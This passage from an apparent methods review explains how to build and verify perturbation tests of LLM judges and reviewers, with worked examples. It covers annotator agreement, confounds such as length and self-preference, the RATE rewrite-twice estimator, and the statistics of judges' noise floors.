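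Three annotators independently labelled all 478 pairs. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs, and all three gave different answers on only two pairs. Before collecting labels, the researchers had set a minimum agreement of 0.75. If a type of edit fell below that minimum, they dropped the whole type and reported it as not measurable. They argue that keeping it with a wider margin of error would still assume there was something well defined to measure.

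The bar applies to raw agreement rather than kappa, the usual statistic, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. For rewrites in a more formal register, annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, almost always that the claim hadn't changed, yet kappa was only 0.324, so a bar based on kappa would have excluded one of the cleanest controls.

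| Edit | Intended as | Pairs | Agreement | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 25 | 0.973 | 25 |
| Widen the population | Scope | 42 | 0.857 | 34 |
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" → "all") | Scope | 32 | 0.958 | 31 |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Scope | 45 | 0.852 | 26 |
| Delete the conditions of the observation | Strength | 35 | 0.867 | 33 |
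| Remove a hedge | Strength | 58 | 0.851 | 48 |
| Add an intensifier ("markedly") | Strength | 51 | 0.948 | 49 |
| Change the formatting | Neutral | 20 | 1.000 | 20 |
| Use a more formal register | Neutral | 55 | 0.976 | 54 |
| Reorder the clauses | Neutral | 23 | 0.971 | 22 |
| Pad the wording | Neutral | 59 | 0.689 | 0 |
| Add a clause that restates something | Neutral | 33 | 0.404 | 0 |

Of the 288 edits meant to change quality, 246 passed the annotators' check. Many of the failures came from one type of edit, in which the model was supposed to restate a single observation as a general fact. Annotators agreed with each other about as often on these edits as on several other types, but they often agreed that the claim had not become broader. Only 26 of the 45 edits of this type had the intended effect. A tester who relied on the label would have counted a judge as wrong for not changing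 its verdict on the other 19.

Human labels have limits too. The annotators worked from a codebook with examples, which taught them, for instance, that removing words can widen a claim. Their agreement therefore shows that people can apply the researchers' definition consistently, but not that they would have arrived at it themselves. The judge needs roughly the same definition for the test to be fair. If two of three annotators misread a pair, it gets the wrong label, which lowers the measured sensitivity of judges that read it correctly.

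### How neutral padding failed

Only 96 of the 190 neutral edits were kept, and 92 of the 94 discarded edits were of the two types that make a sentence longer. Earlier research had found that judges react to length, so Chen and colleagues wanted a control that added words without adding content.

The editing model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is often observed", "in practice" and "as is well known", which add claims of their own. If the hospital authors write that, as is well known, their program was right in 84% of cases, they are reporting the result and also claiming that other people have accepted it, and nothing in the paper supports that second claim. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded pairs, a majority of annotators found that one sentence claimed more than the other. A judge that changed its verdict on those pairs would have been right, but the study would have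 counted it as unstable.

Rewriting the editing model's instructions three times didn't stop it. A short program worked, checking each pair against a fixed list of such phrases before the verifying model saw it. When the researchers regenerated the edits and gave them to the same annotators, the share of pairs in which a majority said the claim had changed fell from 67.4% to 10.9%.

Yet agreement did not improve, going from 0.601 to 0.572, because the first disagreement had obscured a second one about whether a clause that names something more precisely changes the claim. In the codebook's example, "aerosols" becomes "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator still found a changed claim in 32 of the 46 new pairs, while the other two almost never did. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since this annotator had agreed with the others 87.7% of the time on the main batch.

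The codebook had no rule for such clauses. The researchers later added one that treats them as neutral, but they didn't apply it to labels they had already collected, and both types of edit remained excluded. The dissenting annotator had a point, at least about that example. Sea spray and desert dust are aerosols too, so the added clause narrows the claim unless the context is already about engineered particles.

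The researchers noticed the dispute only because they changed their plan. They had meant to use two annotators and a third to settle disagreements, but all three ended up labelling everything. This let the researchers see that one annotator consistently differed from the other two. The original plan would probably have shown only low agreement.

They had caught a similar mistake earlier, before running any judge. Their list of neutral edits had included adding hedges, but a hedge weakens a claim, so by their own definition it changes strength. They say the list had looked fine when it was only a list of names.

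Chen and colleagues chose length and formatting edits as controls because leaving them out would make judges look steadier than they are. The loss of the padding controls weakens the study for that reason, since only formatting remains of the two. Their invariance figure now rests on three mild kinds of edit, and they call it an upper bound.

### Checking that an edit did what it should

Most perturbation studies use a lighter manipulation check. Li and colleagues examined 800 altered passages by hand, 100 for each kind of edit except the replaced ratings. They report success rates ranging from 91% for false criticisms in reviews to 100% for four of the eight kinds. They don't say how many people checked the passages or how often the checkers agreed. They also mention checking 400 of 8,187 false claims, which is hard to reconcile with 100 samples per kind.

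A bigger limitation is that the checkers asked only whether each passage matched the intended manipulation. A rewrite that hid a validation procedure but also garbled the paragraph would have passed. So would the review that went from "limited" to "fatally flawed", because it did become more hostile. The 99% success rate for the soundness edits is good evidence that they removed technical detail, but it doesn't establish that they changed nothing else or that the correct score was lower afterwards.

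*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a preprint on judges' biases, reports a check of the opposite kind. Six computer science students compared original answers with versions that should have differed only in wordiness or sentiment. Three students rated each pair on whether the edit had preserved the facts, reasoning, completeness and overall quality. This is the right question for a neutral edit, although counting ratings that indicate degradation may miss edits that improved the answer.

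Annotators for *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a preprint about judges of AI research agents, checked intended and unintended changes together. They compared the original and altered text side by side, checked that the original didn't already contain the flaw and that the alteration wasn't an unrelated change, and then marked each edit as valid, invalid or ambiguous. But the screen also showed them the type of edit and the scores it was expected to lower. People who can see the expected answer are likely to confirm it more often than Chen and colleagues' blinded annotators would.

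The most explicit checklist comes from Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, a preprint that tests whether judges go easy on answers written by the same model. They work with systems that answer questions from supplied passages. A model picks one fact on which the answer depends and changes it in every passage that states it. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games becomes 35%. Another model answers from the altered passages, and the judge checks that answer against the originals. Each alteration has to pass five gates:

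- *Type validity*: the new value is of the same kind as the old one, and the sentence is still grammatical.
- *Answer causality*: a faithful answer would change.
- *Global consistency*: every rewritten passage supports the new claim, and none still supports the old one.
- *No leakage*: the old value and any clues that would reveal it are gone from the altered passages.
- *Contradiction*: the original passages support the old claim and contradict the new one.

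A language model does most of the checking, and a program looks for leaks. Of 300 alterations, 275 passed. One failure came from a question about a cryptocurrency's benefits and risks for long-term investors. The editing model had written that seventeen past upgrades moved the price, instead of two, and the alteration failed on type, causality and leakage. The consistency and leakage gates would also catch a deleted procedure that still appears elsewhere in a paper. But none of the five gates checks whether the rewrite changed some other fact.

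Even when an alteration passes, the expected verdict can be wrong. Selvam and Ghosh had another model label whether each answer repeated the planted falsehood, and they counted it as a false alarm if a judge flagged an answer that didn't. But the judges had been told to flag any factual error. A person reviewed 25 of these flags and found no clear false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error, such as an answer that credited one regulator's accounting rule to another. Two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. The review was small and relied on one reader, but it suggests that the labels were too narrow for the task the judges were given.

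### What discarding bad edits does to the sample

Strict checks have a drawback, because the edits that pass them are not a random sample of those tried. If annotators disagree mostly about subtle changes, requiring agreement removes those changes and makes the test easier for the judge. Using a model to reject edits it can't detect has the same effect. A check for unintended changes may make the test harder, since heavy-handed edits are more likely to alter two things at once, and removing them leaves subtler ones.

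Some kinds of edit can also be lost more often than others. In Selvam and Ghosh's set, 3 of 12 changes of location failed, but none of 46 changes to a cause did. Those numbers are small, and the 300 alterations were selected from the output of three editing models, so the true failure rates may differ. Chen and colleagues report the share of each type of edit that passed human review, but they logged earlier rejections only by reason, so nobody can now tell which types lost the most edits at that stage. They planned to recompute their results with a lower agreement threshold, which would have shown how much the selection mattered, but they haven't done so.

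Selvam and Ghosh kept their 25 rejected edits and reported them separately as a sensitivity check. This takes little extra work, since the edits already exist. If a judge does much better on the approved edits than on the rejected ones, the tester can read the rejected edits to find out whether they were bad or only difficult.

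## What else does an edit change, and how is that controlled?

Deleting the validation paragraph also made the hospital paper shorter, and a judge that favours long papers would have lowered the score for that reason alone. Length is a *confound* here, a factor other than the intended change in quality that can change the score or keep it from changing.

Some confounds are unintended changes to the text. Others come from the model that wrote the edit or the software that passes the paper to the judge. A tester can avoid some confounds by building the edit differently. The rest need a control, usually another edit that has the same side effect but does no damage.

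### Length

Deleting content shortens a text, while adding invented results or insults lengthens it. If a judge favours short texts, the loss of content lowers the score but the shorter length raises it, so a damaging deletion can seem to have no effect.

Estimates of how much length affects a judge's choice depend heavily on the method. In the preprint *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But these answers differ in much more than length: some are long because they are complete and others because they ramble. A judge that rewards completeness and penalises rambling could therefore show almost no correlation overall.

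Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, constructed pairs in which length was meant to be the only difference. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was supposed to be a tie. Soumik's measure is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Other pairs presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings and bullet points. Five judges appear in both studies:

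| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

A near-zero correlation on MT-Bench evidently does not guarantee that a judge will ignore a change in length in a controlled edit. Some of the preference for expanded answers may be deserved, since an answer nearly three times as long probably contains something new. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the shorter answer (−0.12) is weak evidence, because it reflects a net difference of only six pairs.

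Soumik also cut off the ends of 25 complete answers, and all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, this rules out a blanket preference for short answers. We can conclude little about the other three, because the complete answer was also the longer one.

The simplest control is to keep the length constant. Capping it isn't enough. The benchmark RewardBench pairs better answers with worse ones, and its designers tried to keep length from hinting at the better answer by making it no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, so length was still a hint, but now in favor of the shorter answer.

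If the edit has to delete something, the tester can also delete, in a separate copy, an equally long passage that only repeats what the paper says elsewhere. If the score falls by as much as it did after the damaging deletion, the change in length is enough to explain the drop. Padding the damaged version back to its old length is riskier. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for lengthening an answer with sentences that are on topic but redundant and add no new information. That is the right goal, but Chen and colleagues' failed padding control suggests that a model won't reliably meet it.

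### Corrected typos and smoother style

Language models tidy text without being asked. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review so that it no longer started with a vowel, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the review's many scrambled words, such as "wsa" for "was". The score from an automatic rater rose from −7.6 to −5.6.

The same thing can happen when a model rewrites the hospital paper's validation paragraph to weaken it. If the original paragraph was clumsy, the better prose may raise the score by as much as the missing procedure lowers it, and the judge will look insensitive to the omission.

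Formatting can have a similar effect. Four of the five judges in the table strongly preferred markdown, even though the content was the same. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on average. An edit that also turns a paragraph into a bulleted list could therefore gain points that most readers wouldn't give it.

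To limit this, the tester can let the model rewrite only the target passage and have a program check that nothing else changed. The polish remains inside that passage, and the tester can only measure it, using the neutral rewrite described below.

### Self-preference

Self-preference becomes a confound when the same model writes the edits and judges the results. Li and colleagues, who used GPT-4o for both, suggest it as a probable explanation for scores that rose after damaging edits.

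Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that judges do favour their own answers, but that early studies exaggerated this bias. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent reference judgments of them. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression that accounts for how strict each judge is, and still finds that judges favour their own answers and those of models from the same family. Using one OpenAI model to edit and another to judge may therefore not avoid the problem.

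Comparing answers of equal quality still leaves the problem of guessing. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and may then choose its own wrong answer by chance. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that unjustified self-preference persists mainly on questions the judge got wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the probability that a judge chooses its own inferior answer over a reference answer with the probability that it chooses another model's inferior answer over the same reference. They count only the excess of the first over the second as self-preference.

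Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, this control removed 89.6% of the measured effect on average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 65.4%, but with the control the excess was 23.3 percentage points. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, the probability was 49.2% and the excess was −17.8 points, so it favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own. Most of these judges are older models. Some, such as the larger Qwen 2.5 models, still showed a clear bias with the control.

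Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, a preprint, tested ten newer models in a task without any model-written text. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made it. GPT-5.5 gave its own selections 0.86 points more than the others, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 0.67 points less. To separate self-preference from quality, they fitted this model:

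score = baseline + β × (the judge made the selection) + judge + selector + selection

The judge term accounts for how strict a judge is, the selector term for how good a model's selections generally are, and the selection term for repeated scores of the same selection. β then measures self-preference. It was 0.18 points across all ten judges, but 0.003 when two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores were excluded.

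This is good evidence that these models don't favour their own choices. It is much weaker evidence about edited papers, because an edit by a language model changes the wording, which Chae and colleagues deliberately kept constant. Their experiment couldn't have detected a judge favouring its own model's phrasing.

The usual control is to take the editor and the judge from different model families, but it is more informative to have each model judge both its own edits and the other's. Suppose models A and B each make harmless rewrites of the same papers, and each scores both sets. Model A raises its scores by 0.30 for its own rewrites and 0.15 for B's, while model B raises its scores by 0.20 for its own and 0.10 for A's. Each model therefore scores its own rewrites higher, A by 0.15 and B by 0.10, whereas both would score the same set higher if the rewrites differed only in quality. Averaging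 the two gaps cancels any difference in writing quality and leaves a self-preference of 0.125 points per judge.

### Visible traces and leftover contradictions

Besides leaving references to deleted text, an edit can add phrases that belong in a chat. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, the original reply was a question about what a "task rabbit" was. GPT-4o was told to change only the reply's sentiment, but it returned an explanation of the service that began with "Certainly!"

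A stray "Certainly!" in an edited text might lead a judge to think that a language model wrote it. Chae and colleagues measured how much an explicit statement of authorship can change scores. They told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, and who had really made the selection hardly mattered. A stray phrase is a much weaker hint than a label, so its effect is probably smaller, but the result is a good reason to remove such phrases with a program before judging. The tester can also show people the original and edited versions in random order and ask which one was edited. If they are right only about half the time, the edit probably left no obvious traces.

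An edit can also conflict with the rest of the paper. If the abstract of the hospital paper still mentions the deleted validation procedure, a lower score may be a penalty only for the mismatch.

Li and colleagues' edits may have this problem because they prompted GPT-4o section by section and describe no later step to make the sections agree. Revising every affected passage, as Dycke and Gurevych did, is safer. A tester who can't be sure of finding them all can add a harmless contradiction as a control, such as saying the hospital has 12 wards in one place and 14 in another when the number doesn't matter to the study. A small penalty for this would be fair, but if it is as large as the penalty for the missing validation, the judge may be reacting to inconsistency in both cases.

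### Text that never reaches the judge

Judges often receive text extracted from a PDF, and extraction can garble formulas or lose tables. If a paper is longer than the judge can accept, the software may also cut off the end without warning. If the altered passage is in the missing part, the judge receives identical text for both versions and will appear insensitive to the edit. An edit that lengthens the paper can also push its last page over the limit, so the judge doesn't see text that the tester left unchanged.

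Li and colleagues reduced the risk of garbling by using a dataset that keeps formulas and tables as LaTeX code and preserves the section headings. In an experiment on a small classifier, Reber and colleagues dealt with the length limit by dropping every film review whose original or rewritten version exceeded 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they had applied the limit to only one version, they could have compared a whole text with a truncated one. Because they dropped the longer reviews, their result covers only short texts.

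The most direct way to check that an edit reached the judge is to save exactly what the judge received and search it for the altered passage. If the judge reads the PDF itself, this doesn't work, but the tester can give each version to the same model in a separate session and ask for a detail that the edit changed, such as how many patients the authors kept out of training. If each answer matches the version the model was given, the passage reached the model.

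### A neutral rewrite by the same model

Polish, self-preference and many traces all result from having a model rewrite the text. A tester can measure them together by having the same model rewrite the same passages without damaging them.

Suppose that, averaged over many papers, the damaging rewrite raises the score by 0.10. This looks like a judge that rewards missing methods. But suppose the neutral rewrite raises the score by 0.35. The damage itself then cost 0.25:

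effect of the damage = (damaged − original) − (neutral − original) = 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25

The judge penalises the damage, but its larger preference for rewritten text hid the penalty. The original's score cancels out of the formula, so the effect is the damaged version's score minus the neutral version's. Scoring the original is still worthwhile, because only that comparison shows how much the rewriting adds. Li and colleagues' nine edits don't include a neutral rewrite by GPT-4o, so readers can't do this subtraction for the scores that rose.

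For the hospital paper, the damaging rewrite might be "We measured the program's accuracy on patient records." The neutral rewrite might be "To measure accuracy, we used the records of 2,000 patients, none of which had been part of the training data." The neutral rewrite has to keep every fact, and it needs its own manipulation check because a paraphrase can lose a detail by accident.

The subtraction works only if both rewrites have the same side effects. They should come from the same model and cover the same passages, with instructions that differ only in whether to damage the text. Dycke and Gurevych's control falls short. They used Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, for the neutral edits and an OpenAI model for the damaging ones, so a difference between the two groups could partly reflect which model wrote the edits. Their neutral edits also changed other things, such as spelling and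 layout.

Even when the same model writes both rewrites, the side effects can differ. The model may mostly polish the style when told to improve nothing and damage nothing, and polish less when told to remove information. If the damaging rewrite gained only 0.20 from polish in the example, then the damage lowered the score by 0.10, and the subtraction overstates it by 0.15. Differences of this size also mean little for a single paper, because the judge's scores vary when it scores the same text again.

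### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed a different correction, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They apply it to *reward models*, which give each chatbot answer a single score and help to train chatbots. A language model rewrites a text to add or remove an attribute, then rewrites the result to reverse that change. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other because both should have the polish that the rewriting model adds.

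For example, if the attribute is a positive tone, an answer with a negative tone might score 2.0, its positive rewrite 3.5, and a second rewrite back to a negative tone 2.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the tone is worth 1.5 points. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 1.0. The other 0.5 is the difference between the original and the second rewrite. Both have a negative tone, so the likely cause is something else that the model changed.

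In symbols, let *R*(*y*) be the score of text *y*, let *W* be 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be a rewrite of *y* in which the attribute has the value *w*. For each text, RATE computes:

- *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)) if the original has *W* = 0
- *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)) if the original has *W* = 1

Each difference is the score with the attribute minus the score without it. The average over all texts estimates the effect of the attribute on the score. Reber and colleagues also average separately over the texts that originally had the attribute and those that lacked it, because removing an attribute may change the score by a different amount than adding it. A tester who damages good papers is removing an attribute, and so needs the *W* = 1 formula.

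They prove that the estimate is correct on average, and that it becomes more precise with more texts, under two assumptions. The first is that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typos when it makes a text negative as when it makes it positive. The second is that the effect of off-target changes on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute:

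*R* = (part due to the attribute and to features that rewriting never changes) + (part due to features that rewriting may change)

Under the first assumption, the last part has the same average in both rewrites. If the second assumption also holds, subtracting one score from the other removes that part and leaves only the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues present the proof to show that the method can work, and don't claim that real rewrites always satisfy both assumptions.

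### What the experiments found

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating how starting with a vowel affects the score a reward model gives a film review. The true effect should be zero, but they added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. In the example with the scrambled words, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the two groups of reviews both moved further from zero as more typos were added, while RATE stayed close to zero.

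In another experiment, they scored about 9,000 film reviews with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, to test whether longer reviews score higher. They gradually changed the mix of reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The plain comparison then showed a large effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the RATE estimate hardly changed.

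They also applied RATE to existing reward models and found much smaller effects of length than the plain comparison had suggested. They conclude that "length bias" in these models may be largely an artefact of how researchers measured it. One of their samples, an answer about computer drives, shows how this can happen. The original was a run-on list that scored 0.134. The longer rewrite, which was also neatly formatted, scored 0.174, and when that rewrite was shortened again it scored 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite gives a length effect of 0.040, whereas RATE gives only 0.010.

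The method is also affordable. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, although rewriting whole scientific papers would cost far more per text.

The typo experiment was a favourable test because GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos whichever way it rewrites, as the first assumption requires. The experiments also used models that return finely graded scores. An LLM judge that follows written instructions and gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 may behave differently.

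### When the assumptions fail

Once GPT-4o has corrected a text's typos, a second rewrite has none left to correct, but other changes may build up with each rewrite. Suppose each rewrite makes a paper a little smoother and adds 0.3 points to its score. The original paper scores 7.0, and removing its validation procedure lowers the score by 1.0. The first rewrite, which removes the procedure, then scores 6.3, and the second, which restores it, scores 7.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a drop of 0.7, which is 0.3 too small. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 1.3, which is 0.3 too large.

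For texts that start without the quality, the same build-up makes RATE's estimate too low, so the errors cancel in a sample with equal numbers of texts with and without the quality. They don't cancel in a study that damages only good papers. The tester can check for build-up by rewriting a text neutrally twice. If the score rises both times, RATE will be biased.

Additivity can also fail. Suppose a judge gives every paper without validation a 4, however well written. It gives a paper with validation a 7 if the prose is rough and an 8 if it is polished. Removing the validation lowers a rough paper's score by three points. RATE compares two polished versions and reports a four-point drop, which is correct for polished papers but not for the rough paper the tester started with.

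RATE can also go wrong when the attribute is poorly defined. One of Reber and colleagues' samples is labeled negative in sentiment, although it recommends bouillabaisse as a "great example" of a seafood soup. The positive rewrite calls the soup "wonderful", and the rewrite back to negative calls it "disappointing". The original scores 0.100, the positive rewrite 0.102 and the second rewrite 0.051, so a single rewrite suggests an effect of 0.002 and RATE suggests one of 0.052. RATE's figure is a reasonable estimate of the difference between praise and criticism, but the second rewrite didn't restore the original sentiment, because the original was never critical. Reber and colleagues noticed similar problems with neutral questions and decided to use only datasets in which the attribute was consistently clear.

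### Can a deleted method be rewritten back?

Tone is fairly easy to reverse. A model can make a polite rebuttal rude and then polite again because the facts stay in the text. Deleted information can't be recovered from the edited text. Suppose one paper tested its program on 2,000 patients kept out of training, and another divided its patients into five groups and tested on each in turn. After the soundness edit, both might read "we tested the program on patient records." That sentence doesn't show which procedure was used, so the rewriting model has to invent one.

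The invented procedure may be better or worse than the original, and it may contradict the number of patients in a table. RATE would then compare a paper without validation with a paper that has a different validation. This comparison can test whether the judge gives higher scores for any plausible procedure, but it can't measure how much the original procedure raised the score. The same problem arises with a changed result, because a model that reads only the altered 80% has no way to recover the original 84%.

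If the tester shows the model the original paragraph when it restores the text, the model copies from a source in one direction and removes information in the other, and there is little reason to expect the same off-target changes from both. RATE is a sensible choice for tone, typos and wordiness, but the neutral rewrite is safer for missing methods because the model never has to recover anything.

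If the model also changed other parts of the paper when it removed the procedure, the tester can paste the original paragraph into the damaged version and score the paper again. The two damaged versions then differ only in that paragraph. The pasted text may read less smoothly than the text around it, so the same model should paraphrase it first, keeping every fact unchanged.

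## When is a change in score evidence of anything?

Even with a careful edit and a good control, the tester of the hospital paper has little evidence, only an overall score of 7 before the edit and 6 after it. Whether the one-point drop means anything depends first on the judge's noise floor.

In *Review Arcade*, a preprint on authors who revise their papers to please LLM reviewers, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a language model revise 984 computational linguistics papers ten times, each time in response to an LLM review. When they allowed only superficial edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score. But when the same judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the unedited papers again, 27% went up, 28% went down and 45% kept their score. Much of the 36% therefore has nothing to do with the revisions. There is still some sign of a real effect, because only 22% of the revised papers lost points,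 compared with 28% of the unedited ones.

### How far judges disagree with themselves

The noise floor is easiest to use when expressed as a standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average. In *Style over Substance?*, another preprint, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six LLM reviewers score the same ten papers ten times each on a scale of 1 to 10. The standard deviation for a single paper ranged from 0.48 with GPT-5.5 to 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

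A before-and-after comparison contains the noise of two scores, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single score, or about 0.68 for GPT-5.5 and 1.75 for Gemini. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped and each version of a paper is scored once, the score would have to change by about 1.3 points with GPT-5.5, or 3.4 with Gemini, to stand out from noise at the usual 95% level. The hospital paper lost one point, which isn't enough with either model.

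For verdicts and labels, researchers usually report agreement between runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on identical inputs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

When the models labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, well below the 0.8 that researchers commonly treat as good agreement. Even the steadiest judge, Qwen 3, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Peer review scores from newer open models aren't much steadier. Hatzel and colleagues found that three runs did not all give the same score for 40.5% of papers, and that the runs were more than half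 a point apart for 22.1%.

Some of this randomness comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how freely a model varies its choice of words. In the preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 2,377 school essays and attributed most of the variation between repeated scores to temperature. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but can also lower accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that Llama 3.1 labelled summaries with 58.4% accuracy without random sampling, compared with 61.4% when they took the majority label from three ordinary runs.

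A repeatable score can still be arbitrary. A judge at temperature zero might always give one wording of the hospital paper a 7 and an equally good wording a 6. Re-scoring the same file would never reveal this, so a tester needs neutral edits as well as repeated runs.

Repeated runs also don't make a biased score correct. In Sunkavalli's study, averaging at most two runs was enough to make scores dependable, but in most cases the judges still matched human scores less closely than a second trained human did. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports agreement with human ratings separately from how often three runs give exactly the same score.

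Judges are sometimes steadier than this. *APRES* (2026) reports that a model run twice made more consistent acceptance decisions than human committees. Human committees are a weak standard of comparison, though, since experiments at the NeurIPS conference had suggested that a second committee would replace about half of the accepted papers. In Guo's preprint *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), rerunning four models on up to 24 conference submissions moved between one and five papers across the line between reject and accept. The noise floor varies so much with the judge and the scale that a figure from another study is a poor substitute for measuring it.

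Updating a judge model can change its scores far more than running the same model again. Guo found that the share of papers Claude Opus 5.5 put on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6's share for the same 183 submissions. If a provider replaced the model after the tester had scored the originals but before the edited papers, the tester would attribute the effect of the update to the edit. Sunkavalli guarded against this by having every judge re-score the same 12 essays at three points in the study, and found that one provider had withdrawn a judge partway through. A perturbation study can reduce the risk further by scoring originals and edited versions in random order over the same few days.

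### Averaging over papers

With many papers, the noise in individual scores partly cancels out. For paper *i*, the *paired difference* is

*d*ᵢ = score of the edited version − score of the original

The mean of these differences estimates the average effect of the edit. Its *standard error* measures how much that mean would vary from one sample of papers to another:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of papers. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well.

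Two things contribute to *s*. The edit may really affect some papers more than others, and the judge adds noise. If τ is the standard deviation of the real effects, σ is the judge's noise, and each version gets *m* runs, then

*s*² = τ² + 2σ²/*m*

More runs per paper reduce only the second term, while more papers reduce the standard error from both. For a fixed number of judge calls, scoring 500 papers once in each version therefore gives a more precise average than scoring 100 papers five times. The two designs are equally precise only if every paper reacts identically. The tester still needs repeated runs on some papers to estimate σ and to tell which individual papers reacted.

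For example, Li and colleagues found the largest average drop in an LLM reviewer's scores when they removed methodological details from 508 papers. The overall score, from 1 to 10, fell by an average of 0.07 points. Suppose that the standard deviation of the differences between each paper's two scores was 0.8, a figure invented for this example. That would be the case if, for instance, 181 papers lost a point, 145 gained one and 182 stayed the same.

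standard error = 0.8 / √508 ≈ 0.035

95% interval = −0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.035 ≈ −0.14 to 0.00

Before rounding, the upper end is just below zero, so the drop is barely statistically significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.049. That is the probability of an average change at least this large, in either direction, if the edit had no effect. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the same drop would not have been significant. With either standard deviation, an average change of more than 0.14 points up or down would fit the data poorly, which is more useful to know than the *p*-value.

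### When most scores don't change

Judge scores are usually whole numbers and rarely follow a bell curve, so many researchers, including Li and colleagues, use the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*. It ranks the changes by size, ignoring their sign, and then compares the total of the ranks for increases with the total for decreases. Suppose the scores of five papers change by −3, −2, −1, +1 and 0. The standard form of the test discards the zero. The two one-point changes share rank 1.5, the two-point change gets rank 3 and the three-point change gets rank 4. The ranks total 8.5 for the decreases and 1.5 for the increase. If the edit had no effect, the two totals should usually be similar.

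Using ranks prevents one paper with a huge change from dominating the result. Discarding the zero changes is a problem when there are many of them, as there often are on a coarse scale. Guo had twenty models rate conference submissions from 1 to 4, and they gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. When a judge uses so few scores, a paper can get somewhat worse without its score changing.

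Suppose an edit leaves 480 of 508 scores unchanged, lowers 22 by one point and raises 6 by one point. Since all the changes are the same size, the Wilcoxon test amounts to comparing 22 with 6, and the *p*-value is about 0.004. That is good evidence that when the edit changes a score, it tends to lower it. But 94% of the damaged papers kept the same score, and the average drop was only 0.03 points. A reader who sees only the *p*-value could easily conclude that the judge is sensitive to the damage.

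Reporting how many scores rose, fell and stayed the same avoids this confusion and makes the test easier to check. In Li and colleagues' results, the soundness edits significantly lowered the presentation score, yet its average change was −0.00. If each version of each paper had a single whole-number score, an average change that small would mean the 508 papers lost at most two more points than they gained, which could hardly be significant. Averaging over several runs might explain the result, but readers wouldn't have to guess if the three counts were reported.

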